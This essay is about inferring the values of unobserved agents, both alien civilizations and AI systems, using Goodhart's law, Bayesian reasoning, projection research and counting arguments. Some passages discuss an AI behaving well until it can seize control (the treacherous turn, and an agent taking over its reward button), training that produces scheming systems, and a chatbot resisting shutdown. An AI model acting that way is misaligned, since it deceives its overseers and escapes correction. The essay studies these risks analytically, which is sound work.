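# Estimating the Values of Alien and Artificial Minds Without Direct Evidence

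## What it means to estimate the values of an agent no one has observed

Estimating the values of a mind that nobody has observed means judging what it cares about from indirect signs. Extraterrestrial civilizations are one example. Astronomers have never detected one, yet people argue about how one would treat weaker neighbours, what it would do with a galaxy's resources, and whether humans should be glad or sorry if it reached some region of space first. They have no messages or behaviour to study, so they can rely only on general ideas about how minds arise and what such minds tend to want.

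The problem also arises with artificial intelligence. Suppose a company's AI system has answered honestly, declined to help with crimes and accepted correction in every test so far. The company may have records of a million such exchanges, but it has none from a situation in which the system could do as it liked and nobody could stop it. The company cannot safely create such a situation, so the system is also an agent no one has observed under those conditions.

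### Agents, preferences and values

An agent is anything whose behaviour one can usefully explain by the goals it pursues. It need not be conscious or alive. A chess program is an agent in this sense, because most people can predict its moves better by assuming it is trying to win than by reading its code. A river is not, because although it reliably reaches the sea, treating that as its goal does not help explain its course. A civilization is a harder case, because its members may be agents but disagree too much for the whole to be one.

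An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes or options. Its values are the things it cares about for their own sake, and they partly determine its preferences. Two civilizations might both prefer to leave an inhabited planet alone, one because it cares about the creatures there and the other because the planet has nothing it needs. If a rare metal they needed were found in the planet's crust, the first would still have its reason to leave the planet alone, but the second would not.

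Economists have long inferred "revealed preferences" from choices, and much AI research does the same. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a preference ranking leaves out much of what motivates them. This matters for prediction because a record of choices covers only the options that have come up. Anyone predicting a choice in a new situation has to guess what motivated the old ones.

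Values on reflection are the values an agent would endorse after resolving its own inconsistencies. Philosophers dispute the notion. An agent might reach different values depending on which inconsistency it resolved first, and then it would have no single set of values on reflection. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a machine that tries to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing any goal, and the machine could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by framing its questions the right way. Adults show a milder version of this in framing effects, where the wording of a choice changes what they choose.

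People easily confuse three questions about such an agent: what it wants, whether that matches what humans want, and whether the match would survive a large gain in power. Answering the second requires an estimate of human values as well as the agent's, and Demski and Garrabrant list among the main obstacles that humans do not know what they want. On the third, they describe an idealised learning agent that wants a button pressed, and whose programmers press it whenever the agent does something they like. While the agent is weak, its best way to get the button pressed is to please the programmers. Once it can take control of the button, doing that works better, so the match with human wishes ends even though the agent still wants the same thing. The third question matters most if, as some writers hold, slightly different values pursued with great power generally lead to very different outcomes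 (value fragility).

### Four levels of evidence

At the lowest level there is no evidence from the agent, as with alien civilizations. Estimates can then draw only on theory about possible minds and on a reference class, meaning a group of known cases from which one generalises to the new one. Humans are the obvious member of that group and, for technological civilizations, the only one.

Observed behaviour is the next level up. It is plentiful for an AI system, but for a civilization it could be limited to the waste heat of a large engineering project, from which astronomers could learn something about the builders' capabilities but very little about their goals. Even abundant behaviour does not determine an agent's values, since different combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them can produce the same actions.

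An agent may also make statements about its own values, such as a radio message about the senders' ethics or an AI system's answers to questions about what it wants. These statements may be sincere but mistaken, or they may be lies. A language model also tends to describe its motives in human terms, whether or not the description fits, because it learned to write from human text.

The highest level is an agent's internal workings, which are available only for AI systems. The developer of an AI system has a complete copy of it, which no one has of a human brain. But inferring the system's goals from that copy is hard. Researchers usually identify an internal pattern by what it correlates with in cases they already understand, and it might correlate with something else in cases they don't.

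### Goodhart's law

All of this evidence consists of proxies, which are observable things that people use to estimate something they cannot observe. The best-known generalisation about how proxies fail comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" for a volume that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the volume in 1976, lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern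 made widely known.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had described in an earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The regressional mechanism comes from noise in the proxy. Height correlates imperfectly with basketball skill, so a team picked for height alone will be less skilled than you would expect from its height. Selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for whatever else raised the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it applies to every inexact measure. When estimating values, the equivalent is a noisy sign of agreement. An AI system that gives a considerate answer may care about the person asking,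 or the question may just have lent itself to such an answer. A first message from aliens that contained no threats would be mildly good news, but it might lack them only because it was short.

In the extremal mechanism, the proxy works in the range where people tested it but fails outside that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen in two ways. The observers may have fitted a rule that was too simple but good enough for the cases they had. Or the rule may have been correct for those cases while the world works differently beyond them, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. For values, the untested range usually involves power. "This system does what people ask" and "this system does what people ask while they can switch it off" fit the same test results.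 A civilization's restraint toward equals is also a poor guide to how it would treat a species that could not resist. Demski and Garrabrant add that the failure may come with little or no warning, because the proxy may show no problems under weak optimisation.

The causal mechanism operates when an intervention changes a sign without changing what it indicates. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow will not get taller. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher is closer to the AI case. If the teacher drills pupils in general test-taking technique, scores on two different tests may both rise, while each test becomes a worse guide to performance on the other. Developers do something similar when they train a system on the behaviour they also use to judge it, because training can change that behaviour without changing the system's values.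 *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that this mechanism, unlike the others, disappears if one only chooses among existing cases and does not act on them. A developer who compares ten finished systems by their scores on a new test has to deal with noise, but one who trains a single system until it passes the test has the causal problem as well.

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example at the time, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical one. A reward model is a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its predictions to train other systems. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and systems trained on its predictions would then give longer answers that are no better.

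In the adversarial mechanism, another agent manipulates the sign that observers rely on, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. *Goodhart Taxonomy* places the "treacherous turn" in this category. In that scenario, an AI system does what people want until it has the power to take over, and then stops. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of a system's values, since observers should expect it from a hostile system too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such manipulation is hard to catch early, because an adversary has no reason to begin before the testing ends. The 2022 work on reward models left this mechanism out on the ground that its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. For a civilization, the mechanism would apply from the first message it wrote for human readers. It could apply even earlier,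 since a civilization that hides well leaves the same record as no civilization at all.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the mechanisms appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A method that handles noise therefore may not handle the other three.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the scheme because plain noise does not seem to be what the original law was about, and a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has some force, particularly for an undetected civilization, where nobody has put pressure on any measure. Even there, an estimate of values relies on a proxy, which may fail outside the cases in which people learned to trust it. "Goodhart-style uncertainty" is a convenient working description of this more general problem, not an established term.

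### A worked example of noise

The regressional mechanism is the only one of the four that simple arithmetic can largely handle. Measuring agreement with human values on a single scale is crude, since an agent might share human feelings about pain and none of the human feelings about fairness, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that, before any evidence comes in, agreement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is the average for agents of the kind in question, not total disagreement. Suppose also that a signal, such as a test score, equals the true agreement plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation, and that the signal for one agent is 2.

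Taken at face value, the agent stands two standard deviations above average. But a reading of 2 can come about in many ways. It could be agreement of 2 and no error, or agreement of 1 and a lucky error of 1. Large values of either are rare, and the even split turns out to be the likeliest combination, about 2.7 times as likely as agreement of 2 with no error. The best estimate is 1. In general:

best estimate = prior mean + (reading − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

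With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the estimate moves halfway from the prior mean to the reading. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.7. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the same reading would give an estimate of only 0.4.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. After a reading of 2, someone who starts at −1 because they expect such agents to differ from humans ends at 0.5, while someone who starts at +1 ends at 1.5. With no signal, as for the undetected civilization, both stay where they started.

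### Choosing the best-looking candidate

A reading is even less reliable when it belongs to the best-looking of many candidates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. The errors average out over all the options, but an option is more likely to win if its error is in its favor, so the winners' estimates tend to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on that result, quotes figures for candidates that are all equally good. The best of three looks better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best of thirty by about 2. So if a developer trains thirty systems whose true values are all 0 and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be around 2 by luck alone.

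If the candidates do differ, with the spread and noise of the example above, choosing the top scorer still helps. The best of three scores 1.2 on average and has a true agreement of 0.6, while the best of thirty scores about 2.9 and has a true agreement of about 1.4. With more candidates the winner is better, but its score also overstates its true agreement by more, 1.4 instead of 0.6. Halving the score, as in the formula, gives the right answer on average in both cases. Selection has the same effect when a person goes through thirty arguments about what aliens would value and keeps the most reassuring one.

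When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the correction can change which one to choose. A reader of that essay illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins but had very unreliable labels, the highest of which was 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label got 45 coins instead of 50. Similarly, the AI system that has been tested the least is the most likely to look exceptional.

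Majka and El-Mhamdi find the same fraction in a related setting, where only candidates scoring above a very high threshold are kept. They assume normal distributions and a goal that varies more than the error does. Under those conditions, raising the threshold keeps increasing the true value of the remaining candidates, even as the score becomes less useful for judging which of them is better. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The result depends on very large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors are long-tailed, optimizing the measure further can do harm.

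All these corrections need a trustworthy prior and noise estimate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that Bayesian estimation, the method behind the formula, removes the predictable disappointment, but warned that the calculation is often infeasible and that the prior has to reflect the world well enough. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew the claim that it fully beats even the regressional mechanism. The *AISC team report* on soft optimisation gives one reason. The options that look best tend to lie where the designers have little data about true value, so the correction depends on prior beliefs about how reliable the proxy is there. For an AI system, tests can at least measure the noise under test conditions. For a civilization nobody has detected, the mean of 0 and the spread of 1 would both be guesses.

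## Inferring other minds from our own

When people have no evidence about what someone wants, they usually start from what they would want themselves. Psychologists call this social projection. Someone using it to form a prior about an undetected civilization would reason that humans enjoy company and dislike pain, so the aliens probably do too. The weight this prior deserves depends on why projection works among humans, to the extent that it does, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s.

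### The false consensus effect

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), by Ross, Greene and House, reports the classic experiments. In one, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They would get course credit even if they refused. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused, and each student then estimated how many others would agree. The average estimate was 62% among those who had agreed and 33% among those who had refused, so each group thought it was in the majority. The gap was wider for "Repent". The students asked to wear that sign split evenly, but those who agreed gave an average estimate of 63.5%, compared with 23% for those who refused.

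The effect also appeared when nothing was at stake. In a questionnaire study, 320 students read about a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use film of them in a commercial. Students who picked an option estimated its popularity about 17 percentage points higher than students who rejected it did. Another 80 students described themselves on a list of traits, habits and expectations, then estimated how common each was. On 32 of 34 items, students who fitted a description thought it was more common than the other students did. For example, students who expected someone to discover extraterrestrial life by 2000 thought this view was more common than the doubters did.

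Ross and colleagues also asked students to judge the character of people who had made each choice. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about a person who wore it than about one who declined. Students who had agreed showed no such tendency. People seem to attribute choices like their own to the situation, and different choices to the character of the person who made them. Anyone observing an alien or an AI system would be tempted to do the same, and might infer a deep-seated value from behaviour that circumstances explain just as well.

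Several things could produce the effect. People mostly know others who resemble them, and they find their own choice easier to imagine than the alternative. They also fill in missing details in their own way. A student who pictures a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket will expect to sign the release and expect others to sign it too. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation, finding that the effect tended to be larger on items that left more room for interpretation. Questions about alien values leave a great deal of room for interpretation. Two people who ask whether aliens would be "fair" may have different behaviour in mind, and each may find the answer obvious.

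### When projection is rational

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reanalyzed the Stanford data and disputed the word "false," which suggests that the students made a mistake. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) describes his reanalysis. Students who agreed and students who refused had different evidence, because each knew only their own choice for certain. Similarly, if two people each draw one chip from an urn, and one gets blue and the other red, they should make different guesses about the rest of the urn. On Dawes's view, a person's own preference is a sample of one, which is still some evidence about what others prefer.

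Laplace's rule of succession, an old result in probability theory, shows how much. Suppose you know nothing about how common a preference is in your group, so that every proportion p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. You then notice that you have the preference yourself. A group where 90% have it was nine times as likely to produce someone like you as a group where 10% do, so each value of p now gets a weight proportional to p. The weights must add up to one, which makes the new density 2p. The probability that the next member shares your preference is the average of p under that density:

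∫ p × 2p dp, from 0 to 1 = 2/3

If k out of n observed members of a group have a preference, the probability that the next member has it is (k + 1) / (n + 2). With no observations, this gives 1/2. A person whose only observation is themselves should put the probability at 2/3 if they have the preference and 1/3 if they lack it. These last two figures are close to the 62% and 33% that the Stanford students gave.

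Dawes (1999) later complained that even some professional researchers fail to see that correlation is symmetric. If people are more likely to make a choice when it is common, then your making that choice is evidence that it is common.

The close match with the Stanford figures makes the students' reasoning look somewhat better than it was, because they already knew something about other people. The more one knows about others, the less one's own choice should affect the estimate. If a student has already seen eight others split four to four, adding the student's own choice gives an estimated share agreeing of 6/11 for those who agree and 5/11 for those who refuse, a gap of only 9 percentage points.

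Krueger and Clement tested whether people adjust in this way. In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, and then estimated how many adults would agree. On every statement, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed, with an average difference of about 11 points across all statements. The researchers warned some students about the bias beforehand and showed some the correct national figure after each answer. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the bias, even when combined.

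Students who were told another person's answer gave it less than half the weight they gave their own. Other students read about the sandwich-board study and then learned that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear the sign. After 20 unanimous cases, one more observation should change the estimate by less than 5 points, but students who would have worn the sign still gave estimates about 15 points higher than those who would not. A separate group drew imaginary chips from an urn and made the opposite mistake, since three quarters of them did not change their estimate after the first blue chip. This suggests people who project are not doing Dawes's calculation, even when they arrive at a similar number.

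Projection did make the students' estimates more accurate, though, so they were right to use themselves as evidence. In the first experiment, their estimates had a weak positive correlation with the true figures (0.07), which almost vanished when Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. But the students could not tell how typical they were. Those whose answers matched the population well projected no more than those whose answers matched it badly.

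### One member of which group?

Laplace's rule applies only if the person making the estimate and the one it concerns are interchangeable members of the same group. Before learning what either prefers, there must be no reason to expect different answers from them. This condition is easy to miss in a campus experiment because two students at the same university come close to meeting it. A human and a chess program don't meet it, so a person who likes salty food should not conclude that a chess program probably likes it too.

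For aliens, one could try to meet the condition by widening the group to all technological civilizations and treating humanity as a random member. Humanity then counts as one observation. Eight billion people who dislike pain are not independent cases, because they inherited the dislike from common ancestors. With a single observation and a uniform prior, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 for anything that humans value, whether it is avoiding injury, which one might expect of many evolved creatures, or enjoying music.

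That 2/3 is high largely because the question has only two possible answers. If there are m possible answers, all equally likely at the start, the rule becomes (k + 1) / (n + m). Suppose a civilization could have any one of ten things as its highest value. Observing humanity's would then give a probability of 2/11, or 18%, that the next civilization has the same one. With a hundred possibilities, it would be about 2%. We can't learn from human experience how many possibilities to list.

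One can make the assumption about group membership explicit. Let c be the probability that, for the value in question, humans and the other agent really are interchangeable, and let b be the estimate one would make if they were not. Then:

estimate = c × 2/3 + (1 − c) × b

For a fairly specific value with a b of 2%, the estimate is about 34% if c is 50% and about 8% if c is 10%. We can learn what humans value through introspection, but we can't learn c that way. To estimate c, we have to know why humans have the value and whether the same causes were at work in the other case.

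A language model describes its own motives in humanlike terms because it was trained on human text, not because it belongs to the population that wrote the text. The resemblance therefore does not make it interchangeable with a person. The model could talk like a person without behaving like one when it can act.

Krueger and Clement mention earlier research in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they did not belong to. If this pattern extends to nonhuman minds, people may project much more onto a friendly chatbot than onto an alien that looks like a crab, though neither appearance would be a good guide to c.

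### Using one's own brain as a model

Projection involves more than copying one's preferences onto someone else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The title is science-fiction fans' term for aliens who think like modern English-speaking humans, whatever their bodies look like. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the human brain well enough to predict another person by working through its mechanisms, so people use their own brain as a model, which he calls "empathic inference". To predict what an angry man will do, you imagine being angry and believing what he believes, and you see what you feel like doing.

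On this account, the method can handle people who differ from us in beliefs, mood and personality, because the underlying machinery is the same. Yudkowsky argues that it has to be much the same in a species that reproduces sexually. Complex organs and instincts depend on many genes, which would not work together in a child whose parents had different designs. Human ancestors also had no minds other than human ones to model in such detail. But if an alien has an emotion that humans lack, you cannot predict its effects by imagining that you have it. An alien with no sense of humour would have the same trouble working out why people watch the Marx Brothers.

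This explains why empathy may fail for a mind built differently, but it does not show that such a mind would want different things. Two species might both protect their young for reasons unrelated to shared machinery. Yudkowsky also offers natural selection as an example of something that builds complex machines without having emotions. The example shows that complex design does not require emotions, but natural selection is not a mind, so the example is only weak evidence about whether minds that can design things usually have them.

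### Why people see motives in machines

People readily treat things as having minds. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and typical accounts had the large triangle bullying or chasing the other two. The film showed only moving shapes, so the viewers supplied the motives themselves. Because most of them supplied similar motives, comparing accounts would have made them more confident but no more accurate.

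In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people attribute human traits to nonhuman things. People start from what they know about humans, especially themselves, and adjust only if they know something about the other thing and make the effort to use that knowledge. They rely more on their knowledge of humans when they badly want to understand or predict something, such as a machine that behaves erratically, or when they lack human company. The theory does not address whether they are right to do so.

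Chatbots meet all of these conditions for many users. They answer in ordinary language, most users know little about how they work, their replies are hard to predict, and some people use them for company. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two thirds thought it had at least some capacity for conscious experience, and people who used it more often rated that capacity higher. Those who rated it higher also tended to credit it with other mental states. The higher ratings from frequent users need not mean that they understood the system better, because their extra experience was conversation, which would sound humanlike whether or not the system had humanlike motives.

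### Anthropomorphic optimism and the flour beetles

A person can predict that something will do what a human would want without attributing feelings to it. Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) gives the example of some biologists before 1966, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, who believed that predators held back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. They argued that groups which restrained themselves would survive while greedier groups starved, and none of them thought that evolution had human feelings.

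The trouble, as Yudkowsky explains in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, is that the foxes who breed less leave rabbits for every fox in the area, including those who breed freely. Restraint can spread only if enough of the benefit goes to other restrained foxes. The condition is:

C / B < F_ST

Here C is the fitness an animal loses by holding back, B is the fitness its neighbours gain, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are on average. The condition can hold, but rarely does for behaviour that reduces fitness as much as having fewer young. In one simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruists that lost 3% of their fitness and lived in groups of 25 survived alongside selfish animals. The altruists died out when either the group size or the loss of fitness was doubled.

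Yudkowsky thinks the biologists went wrong by testing an attractive idea against the evidence without first thinking of the ugly alternatives. People looking for a solution to a food shortage go straight to the kind they would like, such as a fair limit on births, and never come up with eating the neighbours' children. Natural selection has no such preference. If he is right, lowering one's confidence in a humanlike prediction is only a partial remedy, since the probability taken from it has to go to some other possibility, and nobody may have thought of the right one. Fearful predictions can also borrow human plans, as when someone imagines aliens as conquerors looking for land and slaves.

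Yudkowsky cites an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who bred flour beetles in the laboratory and repeatedly selected populations with few adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding. The story has become a standard warning against expecting evolution to produce the outcomes humans would prefer.

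The original paper supports less than this. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected some populations for large size and others for small size every 37 days, and compared them with controls. After nine rounds, the populations bred for large size averaged 178 beetles and those bred for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Changes in cannibalism explain part of that difference. But Wade does not say in his abstract that the small populations became more cannibalistic. On average, adults from those populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large populations. These averages combine populations that responded to selection in different ways, so cannibalism may have kept some of them small, though this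 was not the general result.

The beetle experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, both for the theoretical case against voluntary restraint and for Yudkowsky's point about which ideas come to mind, though neither depends on it. The way the experiment is retold is also a small example of a proxy failing under selection, since people keep the version that makes the best lesson.

### The opposite error

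Researchers who study animals have argued about these problems for more than a century, and have put much of their effort into guarding against anthropomorphism. The best-known rule is Morgan's canon, which holds that one should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated it in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then become quicker at it over many repetitions. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

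The case for the canon is strong when, as with Tony, somebody knows the history of the behavior, but without that history it is harder to say how to apply the canon. A chatbot that asks its user not to switch it off may be repeating a pattern from fiction, which looks like the lower explanation. But if a system reaches the same result by a different route whenever someone blocks the last one, a goal may be a simpler explanation than a separate habit for each route. The canon also assumes that mental faculties can be ranked from lower to higher, and there is no agreed ranking for machines.

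The primatologist Frans de Waal thought such caution had gone too far. In the late 1990s he coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. Chimpanzees, for example, make a breathy, laughing sound when tickled. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only several million years ago, so de Waal considered it simpler to explain their similar behaviour by a similar psychology than to suppose that each species evolved its own. His argument supports a high c in the formula above, but it relies on common descent, so it weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. It has some force for dogs, less for octopuses, and none for aliens with a separate origin of life. AI systems have no common descent with humans either, so any argument for similarity would have to come from how developers made them.

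Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, object to treating difference as the default. Scientists often start from the hypothesis that an animal lacks a human trait and demand strong evidence before they abandon that hypothesis. Andrews and Huss argue that this makes scientists less likely to attribute the trait wrongly but more likely to deny it wrongly, a mistake they call "anthropectomy", and that there is no general reason to prefer the second mistake. Failing to find a trait is evidence that an animal lacks it only if the test would probably have detected the trait if the animal had it.

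The same objection applies to agents much less familiar than animals. Anyone who assumes that an alien civilization shares no human values is setting c at zero and b close to zero, and needs to justify both numbers. Low numbers are easy to justify for a very specific value, such as a taste for string quartets, because so many other tastes are possible, but they are much harder to justify for a value as broad as wanting to avoid damage to oneself.

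## Arguments from the range of possible minds

If humans are no guide to an agent's values and nobody has observed the agent, one can reason only from minds in general, considering which goals a mind could have and what it would have reason to do whatever its goals were. Such arguments would have to supply b, the estimate one makes when humans and the other agent are not interchangeable.

### The orthogonality thesis

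*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the best-known claim about possible minds, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A program that finds short routes can find one to a casino as easily as one to a hospital, and Bostrom sees no reason why much greater skill should work differently. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

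Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns only what is possible. It doesn't make strange goals probable, just as the fact that a person of any height can have any surname doesn't make all surnames equally common. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choice. It does rule out inferring that an agent must be kind because it is clever, whether the agent is a machine or a civilization that has crossed interstellar space.

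Bostrom gives separate arguments about which possible minds are likely. He expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and thinks an AI could be much less humanlike than that, partly because a simple goal would be easier to build than a human set of values. This engineering claim is plausible for a system whose programmers write down its goal, but less clearly so for one that learns from human text.

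### The size of the space

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman described the task of investigating the structure of the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. On Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, humans are a tiny dot, and two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person does from a petunia. Because the space is so large, Yudkowsky advised in 2008 against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Even if we count only the minds whose design would fit into a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes, there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim about all of them therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

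The argument is a good warning against generalising about all minds. It does not show that the next agent we meet will probably lack humanlike goals, though people often conclude this because such goals fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The probability also depends on how minds are produced. Almost all possible pages of 2,000 letters are gibberish, yet almost every page in a library makes sense, because people wrote those pages instead of drawing them at random.

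The missing premise is about the process that produces agents:

odds that an agent has a value = (designs with it / designs without it) × (average chance of producing a design with it / average chance of producing one without it)

Suppose there are a million possible designs for a mind, and ten of them share a particular human value. If the process that produces minds is equally likely to produce any design, the probability that a mind shares the value is 1 in 100,000. If each of the ten is 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the odds are about even. From the size of the space, we can infer how strongly the process would have to favour humanlike values, but not whether it does. For an AI system, the process is mostly training. For a civilization, it is evolution and history, including any selection among civilizations.

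### The partition problem

Someone who knows nothing about the process may fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. The probability that an alien civilization shares our values is 1/2 if the only options are that it does or doesn't, but 1/1000 if we list a thousand types of goal with ours as one of them, even though we have learned nothing more about the aliens.

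A list of possible values can also favour humanlike ones. One could distinguish a thousand versions of humanlike values, according to how much weight each gives to things such as kindness, knowledge and fairness, and sort everything else into ten broad types. The principle of indifference, which gives each entry equal probability, would then make humanlike values 99% probable. This is the partition problem. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer any particular division.

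The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the same problem in geometry. He considered a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners touching the circle. He then asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle.
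- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. The chord is longer when the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If you choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

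Each method of drawing the chord gives its possibilities equal weight, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies the paradox to AI goals and compares a list of goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a list of goals can distort proportions just as badly.

One reader of the essay objected that the choice of list hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share on almost any list that nobody has rigged. The essayist called this a counting argument about counting arguments and drew a parallel with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse, presumably very few would give it legs, yet it is not hard to find a selection process that reliably produces them. The parallel shows that an outcome can be a tiny share of the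 possibilities and still be very likely. It doesn't show that this is true of friendly goals, because biologists know what legs are good for, and someone would have to find a comparable reason for friendliness.

The reader also pointed out that anyone willing to bet on the outcome at some odds implicitly assigns it a probability, even if they claim ignorance. The author partly accepted this, but would refuse bets near even odds. A set of probabilities can represent this attitude better than a single number can.

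### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have debated this step mainly in relation to scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith gave a counting argument for expecting it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because good behaviour in training serves that goal, whereas a system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn the same reward. There are thus "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

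Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove neural networks incapable of learning. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that get the 992 examples right, the fraction that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but the network succeeds on them.

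Neural networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing poorly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same examples reached 98.5%. Ordinary training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the data.

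Belrose and Pope think these arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference. The principle works for dice, they argue, only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to the most basic variables, those that explain the rest. If an AI system stored its goal separately from its planning machinery, one might treat every possible goal as equally likely. Belrose and Pope doubt that such systems will exist, because they regard goals as a summary of behaviour rather than its hidden cause.

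Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the wild most small black dots are flies, so a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, and evolution favours neither. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't need to, because selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the animal is likely to meet. That is a fair answer for frogs in the wild, but an AI system with unchecked power would be in a situation where goals that produced the same behaviour in training would produce different behaviour.

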